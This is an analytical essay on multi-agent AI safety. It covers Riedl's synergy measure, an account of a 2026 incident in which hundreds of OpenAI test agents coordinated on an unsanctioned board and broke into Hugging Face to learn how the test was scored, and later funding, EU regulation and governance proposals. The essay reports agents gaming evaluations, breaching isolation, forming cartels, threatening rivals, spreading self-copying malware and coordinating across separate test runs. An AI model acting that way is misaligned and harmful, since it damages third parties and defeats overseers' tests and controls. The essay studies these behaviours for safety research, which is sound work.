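Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tried to measure whether a group of agents is more than a collection of individuals. In the experiment, ten agents each name a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't see each other's guesses or know how many agents there are.

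When agents' numbers must add up to a target, the group does badly if every agent reacts in the same way. If ten agents' total is 20 too high and each lowers its number by 5, the total falls by 50 and is now 30 too low. The group does better if some agents change their numbers while others keep theirs. In a preliminary experiment with groups of 3 to 15 agents, each extra agent reduced the odds of success by about 8%.

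Riedl's measure looks for synergy, which is information that several things provide together but not separately. Suppose that a lamp is on when exactly one of two switches is up, and that each switch is equally likely to be up or down. Knowing the position of one switch says nothing about the lamp, but knowing both settles the matter. One of Riedl's three tests for this is

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

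Here Vₜ is the group's error in round t, Xₖ,ₜ is agent k's guess in that round, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If S is positive, the group's current error gives more information about its future error than the individual guesses do, even when the information from each guess is added together. The test can miss synergy because information that all ten agents share is subtracted ten times.

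Riedl tested 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents for synergy. Only about 3.5% of the groups showed a significant result individually, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, yet the combined p-value for all the groups was below 10⁻¹⁶. A weak effect spread across hundreds of groups could explain both results. The geometric mean of the p-values would have to be about 0.25 to produce that combined figure, compared with 0.37 if there were no effect. A slight flaw in the shuffled data used as the baseline could also produce these results, although Riedl found synergy with other baselines and estimation methods too.

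A third of the groups were given only the rules of the game. Another third were also given personas, with details such as occupation and personality traits. The rest were given the rules, personas and an instruction to think about what other agents might do. With that instruction, the current guesses of any three agents began to predict the group's next error, and agents settled into more distinct roles.

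But the three kinds of group did not differ significantly in how often they found the target. Riedl found that groups were more likely to succeed when synergy and shared information were both high, but neither helped on its own. There was only marginal evidence that the instruction improved results by raising synergy. He also did not compare the groups with a single agent, and says he does not claim that teams do better. So the experiment gives some evidence of coordination but does not establish a group-level capability. It also could not reveal a goal that only the group had, because every agent's prompt contained the goal.

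Larger models gave similar results, but a small version of Llama mostly failed to stop overshooting. Some agents based on Qwen3 got stuck reasoning endlessly about how to reconcile their own strategy with the group's feedback.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) recommends this kind of test for anyone who claims that a group of AI agents is more than the sum of its parts. This would discourage researchers from calling a result emergent merely because they cannot explain it. A positive score still needs interpretation, because the analyst has to choose what counts as the group's state. That choice was unusually obvious in Riedl's task.

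### Seven hundred agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an account by three people who spent six days at OpenAI: two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

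OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the tasks, 30–40% by the test designers' estimate, were impossible to solve in the intended way. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help on a service that the agents shared. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of them seem to have hoped to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat, though OpenAI was not running the check they were trying to fool.

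No person organised the agents. One agent handed out about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 sampled agents had received work that originated with it. The agents developed rules for vetoing one another's plans and, after a case of mistaken identity, a way to sign their messages. Two agents separately invented personal mailboxes, and others copied the idea. Coordination sometimes failed. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan, received none and went ahead.

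Some of this meets the definition of a group-level capability. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it cannot learn from what happens next. Agents on the board found ways to pass information about what happened after a submission to those still running, which no number of isolated attempts could have achieved. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that were beyond the reach of even a long-running single agent. It adds that the agents never found a general way to cheat during the period it studied, and that some of their coordination may have been a distraction.

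The evidence for a group-level goal is weaker. Some agents ruined their own chances of passing the test so that others could learn from the result. Nobody would have predicted this from their instructions. But many of these agents were running out of time or believed they were already disqualified, so they had little to lose. Agents also wrote in their reasoning that they wanted to help their peers. If they did, the individual agents already had the goal, and there is no need to attribute a separate one to the group.

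### Do complexity concepts explain the breach?

The spread of the attack looks like a phase transition. On 11 July, the share of established board users taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours, after one agent confirmed a way into Hugging Face's systems. This could be a tipping point, where each agent becomes more likely to join as more of the others do, even if the attack looks no more promising than before. Or hundreds of similar agents might have read the same news and acted on it without influencing one another. METR reconstructed when each agent found the board and when it joined the attack, so someone with access to the data could compare the two explanations.

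Other changes in the number of active agents had outside causes. The board had 53 contributors after three hours and 76 after six. Many more arrived on 10 and 11 July, when OpenAI launched further batches of agents. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside the group shut them down. Researchers who fitted a contagion model without accounting for these events would wrongly attribute their effects to the group's own behaviour.

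Simpler explanations account for a good deal of what happened.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared training | About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal model, and agents had been building similar boards since at least May | Why so many turned to Hugging Face on the same day |
| Shared incentives | Many agents had impossible tasks, and 97 of 100 sampled attackers wanted access to the scorer or information about it | Why some gave up their own chances to help others |
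| Weak isolation | The agents could all reach the same service | Why they used it to attack another company |
| Interaction among agents | Methods, roles and rules passed from one agent to another | Why the agents wanted to cheat in the first place |

The board's history is also better explained by a shared cause than by a rare accident of group dynamics. OpenAI wiped an earlier board on 6 July, and within about two days new agents had set up two more, independently of each other. Proper isolation would have prevented the collaboration, even without a theory to explain it. Interaction matters more for explaining the scale of the damage, because it let hundreds of agents use a method that one had discovered.

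How far training contributed to the agents' behaviour remains unknown. A researcher suggested to METR that the agents may have followed one another's requests because they had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. The investigation's agreed scope excluded that question. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future inquiries to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour.

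The investigators call the agents a "collective", but base their main findings on timelines, message counts and the agents' recorded reasoning, not on a model of how the attack spread or a test like Riedl's. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents involved, to read most of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. METR warns that the summaries may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were, which is a particular problem for anyone looking for emergence.

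The breach answers some objections to the laboratory studies. Experiments with 10, 12 or 24 agents could have been too small to matter, and Riedl's agents coordinated better when prompted to consider one another. At OpenAI, over a thousand agents, using newer models than those in the experiments, worked together although their developers had meant to keep them apart. But this does not validate the experiments' numbers. OpenAI could not have used the donor game or the letter game to predict how many agents would join an attack, or how quickly.

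Researchers could investigate that in a sealed environment with no real targets. They could keep the model and tasks the same and vary how many agents can read a shared board, then repeat the experiment with solvable tasks and with a mixture of models. If isolated agents tried to cheat just as often, shared training and incentives would explain the cheating. If cheating rose sharply once a certain number of agents could read the board, researchers could measure that threshold. OpenAI has deactivated the internal model that made up most of the group, so the experiment would have to use other models.

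## Did these ideas change funding, evaluation and regulation?

The clearest practical result of either body of work is a $10 million research fund that opened in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face breach. Its backers named the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report as one of their inspirations. Regulators and AI developers have also started to write about systemic risk and about agents that collude, but they may have got these ideas elsewhere.

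### Britain's systemic safety grants

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the British government promised up to £8.5 million for AI safety research, including work on risks to society as a whole, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran the programme. In *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*, the institute used the term to mean the broader risks that come from using AI, beyond the capabilities of individual models. The 2021 roadmap had used "systemic safety" in a largely different sense, for machine learning tools that make an AI system's surroundings safer.

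The institute received over 300 applications and funded 20 projects, listed in *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*. Each project could receive up to £200,000, so the round cost at most £4 million. The subjects include disinformation during emergencies, AI in hospitals and courts, the skills of people who work alongside AI, and the privacy of people near someone wearing a smart device.

Three of the 20 project titles are about interactions between AI agents. Researchers at Edinburgh proposed to study agents in competitive and cooperative games, a team at Leeds chose cooperation among agents in telecoms, and Yali Du of King's College London chose the cooperative behaviour of groups of generative agents. Two other projects are close to safety engineering. Carl Macrae at Nottingham planned a process for investigating AI incidents, and the research centre of Britain's workplace safety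 regulator joined a project on AI in high-hazard environments.

The UK AI Security Institute mentions "emergent behaviours" only when it describes the work on games, so complexity science was at most a small part of the programme. No project title names a network model, a dynamical system, an agent-based model or evolutionary game theory, although titles are a poor guide to methods and the Leeds team could hardly study telecoms without considering networks. The 2025 report cannot have inspired the programme, because the government announced the programme nine months before the report came out.

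### The foundation's own grants

Lists from the Cooperative AI Foundation (2024, 2025) allow a rough check of whether the foundation moved towards complexity science after publishing a report that draws on the field.

| Grants | Projects | Projects that name a complexity method | Closest other candidate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK systemic safety grants | 20 | 0 | Three projects on agents that cooperate or compete |
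| Foundation's list of December 2024 | 12 | 2 | A study of how norms emerge among self-interested AI agents |
| Foundation's list of July 2025 | 5 | 0 | A project that favours strategies with short descriptions |

One of the two earlier grants, worth €172,000, went to Wolfram Barfuss, who later led the 2025 report's section on destabilising dynamics. It was for applying a complex systems perspective to agents that learn in large public-goods games, where each player gains by leaving others to pay for something that everyone uses. He wanted to know when agents would learn to cooperate without their designers intending it. The other grant, worth £166,370, went to a laboratory at Oxford whose interests included combining learning agents with agent-based models.

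The foundation was therefore paying for complexity science before it published the report, and the work it funded may have influenced the report more than the report influenced later grants. The five newer projects cover adaptation to unfamiliar partners, spite and similar motives, coercion, negotiation in humanitarian crises, and the risks that interacting agents pose to international security. The project on unfamiliar partners uses the length of a strategy's description to find strategies that are easy to learn. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam also use description length, to measure complexity, but the project description mentions no model of how a population behaves.

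At least two of the five projects began in 2024, and the foundation had not yet described four other grants, so these numbers are too small to show a decline. The count also depends on the definition. For instance, a simulation of language models sharing a fishery resembles an agent-based model, although the researcher writes prompts instead of rules.

Interest among students has grown. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 240 applications, 35% more than the year before, for a programme that accepted 14 people. One fellow will look for the circuits inside models that let agents coordinate covertly. Another will build a test environment with decoy agents that try to draw others into collusion.

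### A $10 million call

The new $10 million fund is larger and has a documented link to the 2025 report. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, launched it with the foundation, Google DeepMind and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with support from Google's charitable arm. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, researchers could apply for one- or two-year grants of either up to $300,000 or between $300,000 and $1 million.

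Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* describes the research the funders wanted to support. They cite Hammond and colleagues for the claim that making each model safe is not enough, and much of their agenda concerns complexity science. They ask for models that predict how the abilities and volatility of a population of agents change with its size, its mix of agents and who interacts with whom. They are particularly interested in possible "phase transitions" and also want tests of how attacks and failures spread between agents.

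The funders also ask for research on circuit breakers, on keeping agents from synchronizing, and on limits to how fast agents may act. Hammond and colleagues, whose report the funders cite, had proposed similar controls for unstable groups of agents. This is good evidence that complexity ideas affected a funding decision.

The fund is weaker evidence that the ideas persuaded outsiders. The foundation is one of the funders, and Google DeepMind employed some of the report's 44 authors. The funders also credit two other papers, one by DeepMind on general intelligence that arises from networks of less capable systems, and one by ARIA on ways for agents to make secure contracts. They might have launched a similar fund without the 2025 report.

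The agenda also excludes most of the existing theory. The funders will not support "toy systems", such as repeated games with few moves, unless the researchers have a credible way to extend the results to language-model agents that use tools and have lasting memory. Galla and Farmer's random games would not qualify. This is a sensible use of the money, given how little anyone has measured in realistic groups of agents, but each run costs more, so the money will fund fewer experiments. To partly offset this, the funders suggest training small models to stand in for large ones, which Hammond and colleagues had also suggested.

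The funders are interested in agents with different owners, and they also rule out solutions that depend on one organisation controlling every agent. That exclusion looks more awkward after the July breach, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face all belonged to OpenAI, which could have isolated them. Research on detecting collusion could still help a company in that position. The funders closed applications on 8 August and planned to announce their choices in autumn 2026.

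### A legal label for models

Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models, not as the collapse of a system, which is what the term means in finance. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the companies that make a model to those that build products on it and those that use the products.

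Network researchers would recognise the idea in the last condition, that a flaw in one model can reach every product that depends on it. But officials do not have to map those products to decide whether the label applies. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission can also apply the label to a model below that level.

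The EU AI Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk, 10²⁵ training operations, applies to each model separately. If two companies each trained a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, both models would fall below it, even if millions of agents running on them traded with one another all day. A model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations would exceed the threshold even if it never encountered another AI system. The Commission could still designate the two smaller models, but only individually, because the label doesn't cover the market they create together. Banking regulators also call single institutions "systemic", but they score a bank partly on its connections to other banks.

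The threshold is practical because developers can estimate a model's training computation before release, whereas nobody has an agreed measure of danger for a population of agents. But training computation is a crude measure of capability. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the systemic-risk obligations. In a statement that appears with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to consider raising it or adding tests of capability.

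### What the Code of Practice asks for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter covers models with systemic risk, "not AI systems", but companies that sign should still consider the software around a model and the computing power available when people use it.

Signatories agree to identify the systemic risks "stemming from the model", analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable. One of the five parts of the analysis is "modelling the systemic risk". A company could do this without complexity science, by describing how one model might help somebody make a weapon, without considering any other AI. Each company also writes a safety framework with tiers of risk, and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached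 so far. These frameworks therefore also focus on single models.

The Code does mention other agents. Maartje Nugteren, a policy fellow at the Canadian research institute Mila who also works at Microsoft AI, surveyed those passages in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*. According to the paper, the Code lists collusion and miscoordination among the tendencies developers should evaluate, and its safety measures include techniques for safe "ecosystems" of agents. Collusion and miscoordination are two of the three failure modes in the 2025 report, which came out five months before the Code. But economists and competition lawyers had written about collusion long before, and the shared terms do not show that the drafters took them from Hammond and colleagues.

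Nugteren's main objection is that a test of one model's tendencies cannot detect a problem that exists only when models interact. She cites an experiment on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B, which together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% for either alone. If each had succeeded 3% of the time, two independent attempts would have produced at least one success in only

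1 − 0.97² ≈ 5.9%

of cases, so the combination achieved much more than two separate tries would have. Nugteren attributes the failure solely to interaction, which overstates the result a little. The models had no plan of their own, and somebody had to divide the work between them.

Testing every combination of models is impossible. A hundred models can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, even if their instructions and memories stay the same. Nugteren therefore suggests testing types of situation, such as competitive pressure and conflicting instructions. She also wants developers to disclose when they have not tested a model with other agents. The companies that deploy agents would do more of the testing, because they can see which other systems their agents interact with.

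Other parts of the Act come closer to regulating interaction. Once the rules for high-risk AI systems apply, Article 72(2) will require the makers of these systems to analyse how they interact with other AI systems. In May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines that count linked modules as one system if they together influence a high-risk decision. Under the draft, a company could not avoid the rules by dividing a recruitment program into five agents that each look harmless. The draft does not cover agents that belong to separate companies and happen to cause harm together.

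Incident reporting has the same gap. Makers of general-purpose models report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, makers of high-risk systems report to national authorities, and each company knows only what is in its own logs. Even complete logs may not be enough to identify the cause of a failure. Nugteren cites research in which the best automated method correctly identified the agent responsible for a group's failure 53.5% of the time, and the step where the error occurred only 14.2% of the time. These rules and proposals address interaction between agents, but none requires a model of how agents interact.

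### What developers test

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment backed by more than 30 countries, gave more space to agents than its first edition did. According to the summary in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, people have fewer chances to intervene when an agent fails, and interactions between agents add further risks. Nugteren adds that errors can spread and grow as they pass between agents. Hammond and colleagues had made the same point, but so had many others by 2026, so the resemblance alone does not show that their report influenced the assessment.

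Testing had changed less. Google DeepMind wrote in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) that most safety evaluations still analysed models in isolation. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), Will Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, made a similar complaint about system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and their tests of it. He found only two examples of multi-agent tests: some basic capability tests in the card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, a competition in which agents run rival businesses. Anderson has a professional interest in saying that such tests are scarce, but DeepMind had said much the same before the breach.

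Vending Bench Arena shows that even a simple test with rivals can be useful. In the test, Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened competitors and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents, and it disappeared when the company left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8. If the test prompted the change, it influenced a development decision, but the idea behind it came from game theory rather than complexity science. The test revealed a bad tendency in individual models and did not measure whether the behaviour had a threshold or how it spread.

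Anthropic has also run experiments closer to the questions complexity scientists ask. One compared a coordinated group of agents searching for software flaws with agents that each searched a separate part of the code. After adjusting for how much text the agents processed, the coordinated group found about as many flaws as the separate agents. This is the right comparison for a claim about group-level capability. Anderson expects coordination to matter more in real attacks, where attackers benefit from acting before anyone responds and from combining flaws in different parts of a system.

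In another experiment, Anthropic gave agents working on the same code conflicting instructions, such as to convert it to different programming languages. The agents tried to shut one another down, and some escalated to self-copying malware. Each side's defence gave the other a reason to escalate further, which looks like a feedback loop. Researchers could test this by fixing how strongly one side retaliates and measuring whether the other escalates less.

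In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate across test runs that were meant to be separate, and had used accounts that other agents had created. A tester who assumes that runs are independent could therefore misjudge even a single model. If an agent passes because an earlier one left it a hint, the score is weak evidence of what the agent can do alone.

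Anderson also concluded from the breach that a single message or a shared codebase could set off correlated failures among copies of one model, so an AI system that monitors them should come from a different family of models. He thinks that developers usually use a different model as the monitor but rarely one from another family, and that Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 underestimated this danger. He says the 2025 report predicted that groups of agents could have dangerous abilities or goals that no individual agent has. The breach supports the prediction about abilities better than the one about goals.

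### Proposals after the breach

The Australian framework, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, came out on 10 August 2026, too soon after the breach to be a response to it. It divides deployments into three tiers. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations agree on rules for a shared environment. In the third, agents interact on public infrastructure where nobody is in charge. With each successive tier, a company has fewer controls available and new kinds of failure appear.

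The tiers help a manager identify who can act. Their boundaries depend on who has authority, not on how the agents behave, so crossing one is not a phase transition. The breach involved agents in the first tier, where governance should be easiest. The Australian government funded the framework but did not commit to acting on it, and the framework contains no policy recommendations.

On 8 and 9 August, the Center for AI Safety and Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, hosted a workshop on infrastructure for groups of agents. Afterwards, AI Frontiers (2026) published proposals for agent IDs, for "deployment cards" that describe how agents behave after release, and for limits on what agents can do in financial systems. The Center, which was behind the 2022 course on systemic safety, was now working on multi-agent risk, the Cooperative AI Foundation's subject. The workshop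 began less than four weeks after the breach ended, so the Center may well have planned it before the breach.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's own proposals date from 2 September and grew out of a workshop it held with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, at a conference in Paris earlier in the year. The foundation's *New Memo* introduces the resulting document, *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, as a response to the lack of shared terms, good evaluation methods and clear accountability. It lists five areas for action.

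| Area | Proposal | What supports it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identify | IDs for agents and registers of models | Accountability, though a register could also reveal which products share a model |
| Evaluate | Tests of how agents behave with other systems, including conflict and collusion | Game theory, and the idea that a group can fail although each member passes |
| Monitor | Constant monitoring and automatic containment | Feedback loops that grow faster than people can react |
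| Report | Early reporting, before an incident becomes a wider failure | Failures that spread, and safety engineering's study of near misses |
| Incentivise | Liability, insurance and purchasing standards | Law and economics |

The case for automatic containment depends most on complexity science. Suppose that ten agents are misbehaving when somebody notices, and that the number doubles every d minutes. After T minutes it is

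N = 10 × 2^(T/d)

If ten agents are affected at first and the number doubles every five minutes, a human team that takes an hour to respond must deal with about 41,000 agents, while an automatic control that acts within a minute must contain only 11 or 12. If ten more agents were affected every five minutes instead, the human team would have to deal with only 130. Automatic containment is worth its false alarms if problems spread from agent to agent, but is much harder to justify otherwise.

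The memo's title mentions thresholds, but the foundation's announcement gives no numbers. Complexity science could supply some, such as the point below which harmful images die out in Gu and colleagues' model. A regulator could require the owner of an agent marketplace to plant a harmless test message, measure how readily it spreads and fades, and show that the marketplace stays below that point. This threshold would apply to a population of agents, unlike the EU's limit on training computation. The owner would have to repeat the test whenever agents gained longer memories or new connections.

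Some of the proposals are older than the workshop. Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* had argued for registers, IDs and central incident reporting in August 2025. The people involved also overlap. Marta Bieńkiewicz, who manages policy at the foundation and announced the memo, had given feedback on Nugteren's paper. Julia Smakman of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, helped Nugteren organise an expert workshop and commented on drafts of the memo. The agreement between these documents is therefore weaker evidence of wide acceptance than their number might suggest.

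The next step would be for someone outside this group to adopt a rule. On 10 September, the foundation discussed its five areas at an online seminar advertised in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026). The speakers included Sebastian Hallensleben, a chair of the European committee that drafts technical standards for AI. Nugteren wants such standards to include tests of interaction and test environments shared by several companies, after trials to find out which methods work. If the committee adopted such a test and cited the behaviour of groups as its reason, complexity ideas would have changed a rule as well as a research budget.

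## Why did these attempts succeed where earlier ones had little effect?

The backers of the $10 million fund for multi-agent safety credited a report from 2025, but researchers had been making similar arguments since at least 2018. Of three earlier works, one covered AI accidents, one covered failures among AI agents, and one covered a world with many AI systems and many owners. They had some effect, since Hammond and colleagues cite all three, but none seems to have had an organisation that taught its ideas and paid other people to develop them. The lack of such an organisation is the most likely reason they had less effect, although the evidence comes from only a few cases.

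### Accidents that nobody can design out

Maas (2018) applied Perrow's theory of normal accidents to AI in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*. He worked in the law faculty at Copenhagen University and wrote largely for policymakers.

Maas argued that many AI systems fit Perrow's description unusually well, because operators cannot see how the systems reach decisions, and the systems often act too fast for anyone to intervene. He cited estimates that the software industry averages 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code. Operators may also struggle to learn from near misses, because it may be unclear what counts as a near miss in an opaque system. A company that notices one may keep quiet for fear of revealing how its AI works.

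Maas allowed for exceptions. A biased program that advises judges can do serious harm, but courts act slowly enough for people to check its results. In healthcare and transport, everyone involved has an interest in safety, and so a reason to share lessons. Neither exception applies when opposing AI systems meet on a battlefield or in cyberspace, where he feared a "flash war" like the flash crashes in financial markets. These exceptions make his argument easier to test, since chain reactions should be more common where AI systems act fast and compete.

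Maas sided with Perrow in claiming that such accidents are inevitable, though Hendrycks later called that debate unsettled. Maas also admitted that his ideas about prevention were largely speculative. His argument is mostly safety engineering. He mentioned feedback loops and hidden interactions, but took them from Perrow rather than from network models or dynamical systems.

### Agents that cross a limit together

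*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) came closer to complexity science. It described five ways an agent can fail because of what other agents do. Several agents may accidentally push a system past a limit, or waste resources competing even though their goals are compatible. An agent may also exploit another agent's mistaken beliefs about the world, feed that agent false or selected data, or take control of the computer it runs on.

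In one of his models, each agent i chooses an amount xᵢ, and its score depends on that amount alone. What the agents actually want is G, where

G = a + Σxᵢ if Σxᵢ ≤ T

G = a − Σxᵢ if Σxᵢ > T

Here T is a safe limit on the total and a is a constant. If a is zero, T is 100, and each of ten agents chooses 9.9, the total and G are both 99. If one agent then raises its amount to 11.1, its own score improves, but the total rises to 100.2 and G falls to −100.2. A test of that agent alone would show nothing wrong, because 11.1 is far below the limit. Manheim compared this to fishing communities in different regions that each see only their local fish, until the whole population collapses.

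He also cited a real case in which two simple pricing programs on Amazon drove the price of an unremarkable biology book to tens of millions of dollars. Suppose one program sets its price at r times its rival's, and the rival sets its price at s times the first one's. Each round multiplies the price by rs, so the price grows without limit whenever rs is greater than 1. If r is 0.99 and s is 1.25, a $50 book passes $20 million after 61 rounds. Neither rule would cause a runaway price against a seller who kept a fixed price.

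Manheim kept his models deliberately simple and did not test them on learning agents. Several of the failures he described, such as tampering with another agent's data, are ordinary security problems. He complained that AI safety researchers paid little attention to multi-agent failures, but he accepted the argument that a single dominant AI was a more important source of existential risk. That concession may have given readers who worried most about extinction a reason to put off studying multi-agent failures.

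### Many owners and many systems

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, gave those readers a reason not to wait. They observed that most technical work on catastrophic AI risk had focused on one person delegating tasks to one AI system. According to their "multiplicity thesis", this arrangement will not last. Once somebody builds a powerful system that does what one person wants, outsiders will want a share of control, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators will also have a reason to sell copies, and rivals to build their own.

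One of their scenarios involves a dangerous system that nobody set out to build. Group A deploys an AI to manage a service for developing machine learning models, and the AI is harmless because it lacks one key ability. Group B then publishes an algorithm that provides that ability, and Group A's system finds and uses it. Each group might have tested its own work and found no danger.

Critch and Krueger cited the Montreal Protocol, which governments signed only 14 years after scientists discovered that certain chemicals damage the ozone layer. This suggests that people can coordinate once they understand a problem. As counterexamples, they cited the First World War and the 2010 flash crash, in which technology outpaced the people who used it. They declined to predict which pattern AI would follow and recommended preparing for the worse one. That advice is reasonable, but it doesn't indicate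 how much effort the preparation deserves compared with other safety work.

"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" lists 29 research directions. Twelve concern one person and one AI system, while only four concern many people and many systems, the situation predicted by the multiplicity thesis.

### How much notice did others take?

Later work used Maas's argument. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* summarises it and derives measures from it, such as making AI systems easier to interpret, restricting their autonomy and speed, and limiting their use in important social functions. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) cite him when they apply Perrow's lessons to AI. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) also uses normal accident theory, but it cites Perrow's book for the theory, so the similarity isn't evidence that Maas influenced the paper.

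Hammond and colleagues call Manheim's paper the "most similar report" to their own, though they say his approach does not capture every risk factor. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) lists Manheim's paper in its references, but this shows only that the paper was still known. Hammond and colleagues also cite Critch and Krueger for the claim that AI agents can serve their owners faithfully and still cause a disaster.

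All three works therefore influenced arguments, or were at least cited in them. Such citations do not show where a later writer first met an idea. The contrast is clearer in decisions, since the backers of the $10 million fund credited the 2025 report and two other papers, but none of these three works.

### A name for a new field

The Cooperative AI Foundation's subject started instead with *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which proposed a field of research to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. Its eight authors, from DeepMind, Oxford and the University of Waterloo, wrote it for a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They organised the field around the needs to understand other agents, communicate with them, make believable commitments, and build institutions such as norms and legal systems.

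They argued that machine learning researchers had concentrated on the wrong games. In chess, Go and two-player poker, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate. Such games are easier to solve but unusual. There are 144 distinct games in which two players each have two options and rank the four outcomes, and in the overwhelming majority the players have some interests in common.

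Dafoe and colleagues also used keywords to sort papers on multi-agent problems by the kind of game they studied, then counted citations. About 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. The group called this a rough measure, and a word like "chess" may well misclassify some papers. The analysis still gave machine learning researchers evidence about their own habits, which none of the three earlier works had done.

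The paper draws mainly on game theory and the social sciences, and complexity science plays only a small part. Dafoe and colleagues mention that researchers in the 1970s and 1980s used theories of emergence and complex systems to simulate groups of agents. They also compare steering a large population to a problem in statistical physics. Cooperative AI therefore gained its name and first supporters without relying on complexity science, which became prominent in the 2025 report.

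Three of the eight authors (Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo and Kate Larson) also co-wrote the 2025 report, which had 44 authors, and Hammond and colleagues thank Allan Dafoe for helpful discussions. The foundation took its name from the field. So the 2025 report was partly the work of people who had already won attention for a related subject.

### Testing five explanations

The table compares the works on five features that might explain how people received them.

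| Work | Authors' standing in machine learning | Ready research directions | Organisation promoting it | AI agents at the time | Specialists in the mathematics of learning agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maas (2018) | Law faculty | Mostly advice on policy | None evident | Mostly simple programs | No |
| Manheim (2018) | Sole author, no laboratory named | An outline | None evident, but he had a grant | Mostly simple programs | No |
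| Critch and Krueger (2020) | Berkeley and Mila | 29 | None evident | Mostly simple programs | No |
| Dafoe and colleagues (2020) | DeepMind, Oxford and Waterloo | Yes | Cooperative AI Foundation, later | Mostly simple programs | Not prominent |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (2021) | Berkeley, Google and OpenAI | Yes | Center for AI Safety, later | Mostly simple programs | No |
| Hammond and colleagues (2025) | DeepMind, Anthropic and many universities | Yes | Cooperative AI Foundation | Early language-model agents | Yes |

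A good reputation in machine learning probably helped. Researchers are more likely to read a list of problems from people whose work they already use, and the 2021 roadmap came from well-known laboratories. But Critch and Krueger also worked at leading centres, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Mila institute in Montreal. Their work has no obvious equivalent of the Center for AI Safety's course or the $10 million fund.

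The same case is evidence that ready research directions were not enough. Critch and Krueger explained each of their 29 directions with a scenario and pointed to existing work to build on. Hendrycks and colleagues offered directions that researchers could start or continue "in the next few years". Hammond and colleagues say they kept their proposals narrow to make it easier for others to contribute, which shows their intent but not whether it worked.

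It is also hard to tell whether anyone took up Critch and Krueger's research directions, because they expected researchers to pursue many of them for reasons unrelated to existential safety. For example, their work might have greatly influenced a later paper on making AI systems easier to understand, or had no influence on it.

Organising everything around human extinction may have held them back. They themselves blamed science fiction and sensational reporting for putting academics off the topic. Hammond and colleagues call their scenarios illuminating but chose more concrete examples "at a more modest scale". The 2021 roadmap likewise discussed stop signs and malware before anything more speculative. Researchers who doubted that AI could cause extinction could still work on these problems.

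### Timing

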